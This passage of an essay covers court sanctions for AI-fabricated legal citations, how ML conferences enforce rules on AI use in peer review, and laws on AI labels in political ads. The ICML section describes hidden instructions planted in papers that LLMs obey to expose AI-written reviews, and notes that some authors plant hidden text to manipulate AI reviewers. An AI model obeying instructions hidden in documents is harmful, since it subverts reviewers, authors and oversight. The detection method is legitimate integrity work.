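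Ryan Walter, who wrote the National Law Review article about Nebraska and Hawaii, agrees that existing rules have not stopped the problem but thinks disclosure adds nothing. A court discovers that a lawyer has ignored a disclosure rule only after the fake cases are on file, and by then the lawyer has also broken Rule 11.

Florida's rule avoids most of these difficulties. It is uniform, it makes clear to laypeople what to check, and nobody has to decide whether Grammarly counts as AI. It may still be redundant for lawyers, who already had a duty to check.

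Walter would go further and check citations at filing. Lawyers would upload a copy of every case they cite, and the court's filing system would reject any document with a citation that had no matching case. Walter reasons that an invented case has no text to upload, but the lawyers in *Mata* submitted fake opinions written by ChatGPT when the court and opposing counsel challenged them. A filing system could catch such fakes only by comparing the citations with a reliable collection of real cases, which would make the uploads unnecessary.

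### England and Wales

English courts also hold the signer responsible. In *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The court warned of penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It did not create a general duty to declare AI use.

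The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted in early 2026 on whether court documents prepared with AI needed further rules. Its interim proposals required no declaration for written legal arguments if a named lawyer took responsibility for them. But for witness statements at trial, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence, and it wanted experts to explain how they had used AI in their reports. This distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a case regardless of who found it, but a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so it matters where the words came from.

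By late October, the barrister Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. One of the most severe English penalties was given to a foreign lawyer who had put invented authorities in his answer to his regulator's allegations and again in a later email. ComplexDiscovery reports that the disciplinary tribunal struck him off the register, although nobody had alleged dishonesty. The tribunal considered both how he had begun using AI and what he did after learning of the errors.

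### Sanctions since *Mata v. Avianca*

The lawyers in *Mata* represented a man suing the airline Avianca over an injury. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the six judges falsely named as authors in the fake opinions. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had stood by the cases and given shifting accounts of where the cases came from.

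The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. He later called this hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

As cases multiplied, some judges concluded that small fines did not work. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, explaining that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred others. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon charged $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for invented quotations attributed to each of eight real authorities, a total of $15,500. Including the opponents' legal fees, two lawyers owed $110,204.38. The court also permanently dismissed the clients' claims because of their lawyers' conduct.

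Suspensions followed in 2026. The Ninth Circuit barred the two lawyers in *Lnu* from practising before it for six months and ordered each to pay $2,500. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals extended one lawyer's six-month suspension to the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security, a significant penalty because the lawyer's firm mainly handles immigration cases.

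On 8 June 2026 a federal court in northern Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute over legal fees. The plaintiff's lawyer had drafted with generative AI and the city's lawyer had used an AI tool for research, and neither had verified the cases they cited. Both came from outside the district and had permission to appear only in this case. The court revoked that permission, barred them from appearing in the district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500. It also removed two local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each for not reviewing the filings. Courts rely on opposing lawyers to catch each other's mistakes, but lawyers who do not check their own citations may not check the other side's.

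Fee awards give opponents a better reason to check citations. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of false AI citations and then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, a harsher penalty than any of the suspensions above, but her invented cases were only part of the reason. When a federal court told her to produce four cases it could not find, she filed 1,395 pages of other case law instead. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) shows that the complaint covered five client matters, including her neglect of a roofing dispute, which led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her.

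Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. Of these, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

### The fabrication and the lie afterwards

Judges often punish lawyers for both the false filing and what the lawyers say when someone questions it. The table separates the two. Most of its cases come from Vaquill AI, and the last comes from eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026).

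| Case | What was false | Response when questioned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, February 2025 | Eight of nine cited cases | Prompt withdrawal and admission of AI use | Removal from the case and $3,000 for the drafter; $1,000 each for two signers |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Five citations | Admission of ChatGPT use in the written response | Reprimand, removal from the case and bar referral for three lawyers |
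| *United States v. Farris*, April 2026 | Three quotations and the holdings of two real cases | Prompt and candid admission | Removal, loss of the fee for the appeal and referral for possible discipline |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | 16 quotations and five other statements | No mention of AI in the first response | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Nonexistent cases, quotations and descriptions of real cases | Claims of typing errors and repeated denials of AI use | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
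| *Miller v. Regions Bank*, May 2026 | Four quotations | Dishonesty and deletion of the ChatGPT history | Reprimand, removal, six-month suspension and bar referral |

In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that an early admission might have reduced the penalty. The Ninth Circuit said its discipline was severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. But honesty does not guarantee a lighter penalty. The lawyers in *Johnson* admitted using ChatGPT and still lost the case and faced a bar referral, while the lawyer in *Fletcher* was evasive and paid a modest sum.

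*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly every serious error led to a serious penalty, but lawyers who promptly admitted the problem faced serious consequences much less often. Candour may not explain all of the difference, since lawyers who made the worst errors may also be the most tempted to hide them.

Once an error comes to light, these courts do care which tool produced it. The Ninth Circuit expects lawyers who discover a false citation to tell the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose its source, including AI. Its order is binding precedent in that circuit, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes. This disclosure duty is much easier to enforce than one on every filer, because the court already has a false citation and a reason to demand an explanation. Destroying the evidence may not hide AI use, since the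 judge in *Miller* inferred from the deleted chat history that ChatGPT had produced the quotations. The Ninth Circuit also ordered the firm in *Lnu* to certify its AI use and citation checks in future filings for two years, although it imposes no such duty on other lawyers.

### Whether sanctions deter

Charlotin's database held 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison, and 719 by January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were American. These totals are cumulative and would rise even if sanctions were working, so the number of new cases is more informative. Charlotin had recorded 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026, and the database grew by about five cases a day between then and October. The pace earlier in the year was similar or slightly faster. American cases involving lawyers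 rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

Fabricated citations have clearly not gone away, but this does not prove that sanctions fail. Lawyers use AI much more than they did in 2023, so fabrications could increase even as the average user becomes more careful. Judges and opponents also look for invented cases more often, and a judge who once would have ignored a strange citation may now write about it. The database covers only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, and some of those end in a warning. Social Science Space notes that even several hundred cases are few compared with the volume of American litigation.

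Many of the people in the database also have little reason to fear the best-known penalties. In about three-fifths of the American cases (885), the person had no lawyer. A court can fine such people, strike their documents or restrict their filings, but they have no law licence to suspend. Many of the entries from May 2026 record only a warning, and one Ohio litigant who cited five invented cases paid $100. Someone representing themselves for the first time may also never have heard of *Mata*.

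A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, found that 90 percent of the firms were solo practices or small firms. Such firms may have fewer people to check a brief and less access to expensive databases. They also handle much of the litigation, so the figure doesn't show that they make these errors more often per filing.

Some lawyers have repeated their mistakes. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal court in Colorado ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay $3,000 in 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations, and another $5,000 in 2026 after a brief misattributed a real decision to a higher court. In another case, a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that the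 judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but granted part of his motion. The lawyer had believed the corrected version was accurate, so he didn't think he was taking a risk. A larger fine deters someone like him only if it persuades him to check.

The Sixth Circuit wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". But judges see the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter, not those who read about them and checked the cases they cited.

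Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* calls for the federal judiciary to publish aggregate figures on AI-related sanctions. These figures would help researchers compare courts and penalties, but would cover only people who were caught. To measure how often people file invented cases, a court could take a random sample of filings every few months, including those nobody has challenged, and check every citation. This would be fairly cheap because software can check whether a case exists. Researchers could then compare the rate in Florida before and after June 2026 with the rate in states that did not change their rules, separately for lawyers and for people representing themselves. They could also track whether suspended lawyers reoffend less than fined ones.

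### Real cases, false descriptions

Checking whether a cited case exists does not show whether it supports the argument. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes fabrications (cases or quotations that do not exist) from inaccuracies (real citations that are described wrongly). The court thinks inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run because they are harder to notice.

When the lawyers in *Lnu* tried to correct their brief, they replaced the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" with a real case, *Udo v. Garland*. They had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution, but *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to explain why an earlier case was different. A search would have confirmed that the citation to *Udo* was correct, so the judges had to read the opinion to discover that it did not support the lawyers' point. The judges acknowledged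 that some inaccuracies are hard to tell apart from poor legal reasoning. Lawyers were overstating precedents long before they had chatbots, and a judge cannot sanction every weak argument.

Invented quotations are easier to deal with because a text search of the cited opinion can expose them. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California case, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false, although most of the cases were real. A program that checked only whether the cases existed would have missed most of the false quotations.

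Specialist legal tools make such errors too. These tools usually retrieve real documents before they write an answer, which should reduce the number of invented cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in such tools. The underlying models have changed considerably since, so these figures may not reflect current error rates. But the problem still appeared in *Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool from the company behind Westlaw. His briefs contained invented quotations and misstated the holdings of two real cases, though none of the cases they cited were invented.

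Florida's new certificate requires authorities to be "accurately cited" as well as real. It is debatable whether a lawyer violates that requirement by citing a real case, with the right name and page, for something it does not support. A court can sanction such a lawyer under Rule 11, but it has to judge whether the lawyer's reading of the case was unreasonable.

### Careful users

Under a verification duty, as in Ontario, a lawyer who has AI write an entire brief and then checks every case has done nothing wrong. Supporters see no reason to object, since the court receives accurate law and the client may pay less. The duty catches people who do not check their citations, but by design the court learns almost nothing about hidden AI use by anyone else.

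Some people who conceal AI use are less scrupulous. A lawyer might confirm that every cited case exists without reading any of them. Such people are still caught fairly often because models invent quotations or describe cases absurdly. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, courts will have less evidence that a lawyer used AI and, more importantly, that the lawyer didn't read the cases. Increasingly, judges will be able to find the remaining errors only by reading the sources carefully.

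Courts may also care about more than accuracy. Judge Vaden's order was meant to protect confidential business information, which a lawyer can leak to a chatbot while filing a flawless brief. A witness statement can be plausible even though AI has reworded the account into something the witness would never have said. Checking citations does not help with either problem, so the court has to ask how the person produced the document.

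## The case for gathering proof in advance: peer review at machine-learning conferences

A judge can look up a cited case, but a peer review is mostly opinion. If a reviewer calls an experiment unconvincing, conference organisers cannot look up whether the reviewer formed that view or pasted it from a chatbot. They have usually had to guess from the writing style. Some now prefer to design the review process in advance so that anyone who breaks the rule on AI use is likely to leave a trace that an honest reviewer would not.

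Machine-learning conferences have to supervise many reviewers. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, when the conference had 17,886 reviewers (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). These conferences publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals, so a rejection can affect a researcher's career.

### Two policies and an explicit promise

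ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) describe two small surveys of past reviewers that led them to offer a choice of policies in 2026. In the second survey, which drew 74 replies, about 40 percent strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred limited use.

Reviewers under the 2026 ban could not use an LLM at any stage, although the organisers excused accidental use through search engines and spelling checkers. Reviewers under the limited-use policy could ask an LLM to explain background concepts, find related work and polish a review they had written. According to ICML's published examples, they could not ask it to summarise the paper, identify its weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors.

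Authors could insist on the ban for their own papers, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track. In return, they had to be willing to follow the ban when they reviewed. Half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The organisers say they assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

The ban was easier to enforce because the reviewers bound by it had agreed to it, and the reviewing website repeated the assigned policy beside every paper. But the organisers admitted that they could not realistically enforce parts of the limited-use policy, such as the requirement to choose tools that do not train on users' data.

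### How the check worked

ICML enforced the ban with its hidden-instruction check, drawing the two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed such instructions more than 80 percent of the time.

When the reviews arrived, software searched each one for its paper's two phrases. A person then inspected every match, because a reviewer might have noticed the instruction and mentioned it. Agarwal and colleagues did not use AI-text detectors to find violations.

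The organisers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1 percent of all reviews and 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. They deleted these reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews. The organisers removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML also requires each submission to nominate one author as a "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's papers in exchange. Of the 506 people, 398 held this role for papers still under consideration. The organisers desk-rejected the 497 papers that had nominated them, about 2 percent of all submissions.

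### Calculating the risk of a false accusation

The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review written under the ban at 1 in 10,000. They could calculate this because they had chosen the phrases at random before anyone wrote a review.

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. If the organisers draw one phrase at random from a list of *N*, an honest review that contains *k* of the listed phrases has a *k*/*N* chance of containing the drawn one. This holds whatever the reviewer's habits, because the reviewer wrote without knowing which phrase the organisers had drawn.

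Requiring two phrases makes a coincidence much less likely. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose an honest review contains eight of the phrases, which form 28 pairs. The chance that one of them is the chosen pair is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 500 million. Even if all 53,000 reviews contained eight phrases, the chance of any false match would be at most about 1 in 10,000, close to the organisers' figure.

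No such calculation is possible for a test based on writing style. A phrase typical of chatbots might appear in only one human review in 1,000, but a reviewer who habitually uses it would be flagged every time. Old reviews are also a poor guide to new ones, since people's writing changes, partly because they read AI text. Even if the rate of 1 in 1,000 applied equally to everyone, testing 53,000 human reviews would produce about 53 false accusations.

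Detection also depends on the length of the list from which the planted phrases are drawn. Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-generated reviews containing planted phrases into 10,022 real reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When they drew invented citations from about 110,000 possibilities, they found all 100 while keeping the chance of any false flag below 1 percent. With a list of only 1,000 technical terms, they found none under the same limit, because human reviews contained so many of the terms. Neither test flagged a human review.

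The calculation accounts only for coincidence, so the organisers still needed people to rule out other innocent explanations. A match also does not show how much of the review came from the model. Agarwal and colleagues said they had established only that an LLM played some part in the flagged reviews, which was enough under a complete ban, and that they were not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

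### Reviewers the check missed

The check was easy to evade, especially as its existence was public for almost the entire review period.

Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of ICML's reviewers in July 2026. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5 percent) admitted using an LLM. The check had flagged fewer than 5 percent of the reviewers under the ban. The survey excluded people the organisers had already caught, and reviewers who had won awards for their work were more likely to answer, so the true rate of violations could differ considerably. But the gap is large enough to show that passing the check is weak evidence of compliance.

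Reviewers also broke the limited-use policy, with 36.5 percent admitting at least one forbidden use, most often asking the model to brainstorm feedback or questions. People who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they had not known which uses were allowed.

### What the ban changed

ICML also ran a randomised trial of the two policies. The organisers took the papers whose authors allowed limited AI use, moved a random tenth to the ban, and left the rest under the limited-use policy. Kim and colleagues compared the results.

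| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Average quality rating, from −2.5 to 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, rated the quality of the reviews. They rated reviews under the limited-use policy slightly higher, but those reviews were also about 7 percent longer, and adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings.

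In a second comparison, reviewers were randomly assigned to two groups. For 940 papers reviewed by both groups, average scores differed by only 0.002 points, and quality ratings did not differ meaningfully.

These results do not show that AI use is harmless, because many reviewers ignored the policy they had agreed to follow. The policies had some effect on behaviour. In a sample of reviews, an AI-text detector classified as human-written 48 percent of those from people randomly assigned to the ban, against 35 percent of those from people allowed limited use. But the trial measured the effect of announcing a policy, which is smaller than the effect of removing AI. Area chairs may also have given high ratings to fluent reviews that contained errors.

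### Objections to the trap

Some reviewers resent the deception. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, says that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship peer review depends on.

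Auer also described a risk to authors. When he found hidden text in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and he initially rejected the paper. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors have done this. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper by an author who tries it. The NeurIPS committee said it had told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers, but it could not correct those who marked a paper down without saying why.

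Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, told The Transmitter that researchers had given the check "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving reviews pasted from AI tools. In response to the complaint about deception, ICML can also point out that the check was public knowledge and that reviewers had agreed to the ban.

NeurIPS may not have had the same protection against false accusations as ICML. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. One of the phrases NeurIPS used was "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. If the conference reused ordinary phrases, ICML's calculation would not apply. The committee declined to discuss the details because that would make the check less effective.

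The penalties also affected people who had done nothing wrong, because when ICML rejected a paper over its reciprocal reviewer's conduct, every co-author lost it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their papers rejected. For other abuses, such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers, they said penalties could extend to group leaders who knew nothing about them, and they urged leaders to supervise their co-authors closely.

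Supervision is a better answer for manuscripts than for reviews. Co-authors can read a manuscript before submission, but they cannot inspect a colleague's reviews, which ICML requires reviewers to keep confidential. The penalty also depended on whether the flagged reviewer was a reciprocal reviewer for an active submission. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not had their reviews removed, but no paper was rejected because of them. The organisers can reply that each paper's authors nominate a reviewer and benefit from other people's reviews, so they share responsibility for the person they choose. A conference of volunteers also has little power over authors without a penalty that matters to them.

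Atito's main objection was that traps leave the larger problems of peer review untouched and put too much blame on reviewers. The ICML trial gives this some support, since the ban did not measurably improve reviews. Enforcement also made work for area chairs, who had to replace deleted reviews. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers can fail in many ways without AI and that the check addressed only one kind of failure. Their strongest defence is that the ban was also meant to keep a promise, as well as to protect the quality of reviews. Thousands of authors had asked that nobody give their unpublished work to an LLM, and the conference had agreed to respect this.

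### ICLR's use of detectors and human checks

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use and held them responsible for the output. In late 2025, Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reported an analysis that classified 21 percent of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated.

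ICLR responded that it would use AI-text detectors to select papers for closer examination but would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a violation. It had more than 75,000 reviews, too many for people to screen unaided. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and alerted area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs then considered this result alongside other signs of poor quality. The organisers were not targeting reviewers who had used an LLM to help write a sensible assessment.

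The concrete evidence against papers was often fabricated citations. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An area chair therefore checked the flagged references, and then the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and allowed appeals. It desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions in total, but did not say how many involved fabricated citations.

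This procedure protects people from being punished because of an unreliable detector result. But it also meant that ICLR enforced its disclosure duty largely by looking for bad work. An author who used an LLM extensively, disclosed nothing and checked every reference ran little risk, even though such papers could be rejected under the rules. ICML's check could catch a reviewer who pasted in an accurate LLM-written review, which ICLR's approach was not designed to do.

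### Fabricated citations at other venues

Other research venues have also punished fabricated citations without proving who or what invented them. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) withdrew its acceptance of more than 100 papers for its 2026 conference after final checks found references to nonexistent work. Human experts had confirmed the results of an automated search. ACL said the violation was the same whether a person or an LLM had made up the reference. The authors had to resubmit their papers through the normal process.

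arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced a stricter penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked an LLM's output. 404 Media reports that his examples included fabricated citations and leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as a note telling the author to replace sample figures with real results. After the ban, authors would have to get papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

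arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can apply for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv demands peer review only in some cases, typically for three papers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, but would not suspend thousands of physicists because one member of their collaboration posted a paper without permission. In that case it would expect the collaboration to identify and discipline the person, and might suspend them itself.

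Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the policy but doubted that arXiv could apply it at scale. A careful author can also easily remove the evidence arXiv looks for. Like the courts' sanctions for invented cases, the penalty mainly encourages people to check their work, and undisclosed AI use goes unpunished when the paper contains no obvious errors.

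### Drafts and prompts as evidence

Authors can also preserve evidence by keeping their prompts and drafts, as Elsevier advises. In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, asked some authors for this kind of record.

The track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. They also had to declare any AI use. The organisers ran the commercial detector Pangram on the submissions and calculated what share of each paper's passages it classified as AI-written. NeurIPS then rejected 178 papers, 18.4 percent of the total:

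- 77 had scores of at least 90 percent, which the organisers treated as sufficient on their own.
- 79 had scores of at least 80 percent and an additional ground for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors.
- 22 had scores of at least 50 percent, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

These authors normally could not appeal. Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 percent with no other grounds for suspicion. Their authors could avoid rejection by supplying an online version history that identified the versions before AI editing, right after the heaviest AI editing, and at submission. They had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked its changes.

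The organisers argued that authors who use AI extensively should have to prove that they used it properly. Reviewers cannot tell whether an author verified every AI-written line, and the organisers thought it unfair to make the research community investigate. A version history is better evidence of this than a detector's result because it shows which ideas existed before the AI contributed. Fabricating a plausible one would also take considerable effort.

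The track's published policy required authors to declare their AI use but gave no instruction to save drafts, so an honest author who had overwritten earlier versions might have had nothing to submit. Institutions could largely avoid this problem by announcing the requirement before authors start writing. The NeurIPS organisers expect records of drafting to become standard. Authors who used no AI would still need to keep drafts in case a detector wrongly flagged their work.

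The thresholds gave authors a reason to disclose AI use. A paper that scored 60 percent faced rejection if its authors had denied using AI, but not if they had admitted it. But the rule was harshest on authors who truthfully denied using AI and whose papers the detector still flagged.

### Supplying the tool

A conference can also provide the LLM and record how reviewers use it. The 2026 handbook for the NeurIPS main track allows reviewers to use only the conference's own LLM, and only on designated papers (NeurIPS, 2026). In the accompanying experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns each participant's papers to review without AI, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. It logs every prompt and answer.

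The logs replace names with random codes because they are meant for research, not discipline. A conference that kept the names could compare a review with the conversation behind it and see whether the reviewer had asked for help with a difficult proof or for a complete verdict. That would make a limited-use policy much easier to enforce than it was at ICML. But as Kim and colleagues point out, reviewers given one tool can still use another, and a reviewer who wanted a forbidden verdict would have good reason to do so.

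## The dispute over AI labels in political advertising

An election authority has far less control over a campaign than a conference has over its reviewers, because a campaign can make an advertisement with any tool and publish it without approval. But AI content is often easier to recognise in politics than in a peer review, because many of the scenes are absurd and the politicians in them can deny that they happened. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the state should force campaigns to label such scenes, and whether it can act before the vote against campaigns that refuse.

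MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, an overview from a company that tracks legislation, lists 31 American states with laws on the subject. Most of these laws require a disclaimer, and a few ban deceptive AI content altogether. Many apply only in the 90 days before an election.

### The arguments for and against labels

Supporters of AI labels argue that voters are entitled to know when a realistic video shows something that never happened. Voters can ask for evidence when a campaign calls its opponent corrupt, but a fake video of the opponent taking a bribe looks like the evidence. The campaign already knows the scene is fake and can say so in a few words, and a label would still let it show the video. American law has long required campaigns to state who paid for an advertisement. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices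 upheld such notices, even though the Court struck down a ban on corporate election spending in the same case. Labels also work faster than defamation suits, which are unlikely to finish before the election.

Opponents answer that satire depends on pretending, and that a compulsory notice spoils the joke for an audience that mostly understood it. Someone also has to decide which videos are realistic and which are satirical, and in many states that person is an elected official from one of the parties. Small campaigns and private citizens may avoid mocking politicians if doing so could get them investigated.

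An AI label is also a poor guide to whether an ad is deceptive. A campaign can mislead people with a genuine clip taken out of context without having to label it, while an AI-generated video may quote its target correctly. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, repeats things Talarico really said while rewriting the Book of Genesis and drawing on a Bible in crayon. A notice that AI generated some of the video appears after 20 seconds, when most viewers have probably already realized this.

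Opponents add that existing law reaches some deception. In January 2024, the political consultant Steve Kramer used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls discouraging New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million under its rules against falsifying caller identification, which apply whether or not AI is used. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges, including voter suppression. Defamation law also has limits, because an American politician has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and cannot win if the audience would not have taken the statement as fact.

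### How Oregon's law works

The statute that the Oregon Legislature passed in 2024, Senate Bill 1571, requires a disclosure on any campaign communication that contains "synthetic media". This means an image, audio recording or video of a person that someone has intentionally manipulated, with AI or similar technology, to create a realistic but false result. The result must also meet two conditions:

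- A reasonable person would believe that it depicts a real individual's appearance, speech or conduct, although the depicted event did not occur.
- It gives a materially different impression from the one a reasonable person would get from "the unaltered, original version".

Oregon's disclosure requirement applies all year, no matter how little the campaign spent. MultiState lists Oregon among the states that ban political deepfakes even with a disclaimer, but the statute allows them if they carry one.

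The statute exempts satire, parody and content that relies mainly on a performer's ability to impersonate a candidate without technology. Websites and broadcasters are not liable for advertisements that a campaign pays them to carry. News organisations can show synthetic media if they tell the audience that its authenticity is in doubt.

Any Oregon voter can complain until at least 90 days after the election, but not anonymously. The Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections, examines the complaint and decides whether to investigate. If the Secretary finds a violation, the state's next step is a lawsuit, which the courts must prioritize. A judge can order the campaign to stop, even without proof that the advertisement harmed anybody. If the state proves a violation, the judge must impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the state rather than the person depicted. The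 losing side pays the winner's legal fees, so the state risks money by bringing a weak case. The statute sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

### The Lockwood videos

Oregon's law had its first tests in 2026. The best known involves Jonathan Lockwood, who ran for a Republican nomination to Congress and posted a series of AI videos on social media. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes two of them. In one, the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum wears an exaggerated McDonald's uniform and hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In the other, Bynum has claws, Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes, and the two menace terrified children beneath a statue of a winged goat. Neither video had a label. The second had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by July.

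Mary Doyle, a Democrat running in a different congressional district, complained on 15 May. Lockwood lost the primary a few days later. He denies breaking the law. He told election officials that the videos were too outrageous to be mistaken for reality and pointed out that the statute exempts satire. He also calls the law unconstitutional and accuses Democrats of passing it to suppress speech, although large majorities of both parties voted for it.

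Lockwood has a good argument under the first condition, because a reasonable person would recognise Bynum but would not believe that she has claws. The state could reply that the depiction only has to be "of a real individual", which it plainly is. But the recording must also be realistic, and commenters on Facebook immediately identified both videos as AI.

The second condition may be an even greater obstacle because it requires comparing the altered recording with an original, and a scene generated entirely by AI has no original. A court might instead compare the video with Bynum's real conduct, since lawmakers were worried about this technology, but the text does not provide for that comparison. Another of Lockwood's posts appeared to show rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland. Viewers could more easily have believed that scene, but the law might not cover it because it applies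 only to depictions of an individual.

Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* reported in August that the investigation was still open. No decision appears to have followed before the 3 November general election, and Lockwood does not seem to have paid any penalty.

### Complaints in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in other states faced similar complaints. The table lists six from 2026, in rough order of date.

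| Who published the content | What it showed | Who complained | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooke West, candidate for an Oregon county commission | Allegedly AI-altered images of herself | A consultant whose company a rival campaign had paid | Under investigation in July |
| Jonathan Lockwood, Oregon | Bynum and Kotek in invented scenes | A Democratic candidate in another district | Under investigation in August |
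| Independence Institute, a Colorado think tank | A state senator as a grocery cashier | The senator | Dismissed; reported on 25 November |
| Bruce Blakeman, candidate for governor of New York | The governor and New York City's mayor in invented scenes | The chair of the state Democratic committee | With the Board of Elections; no decision reported |
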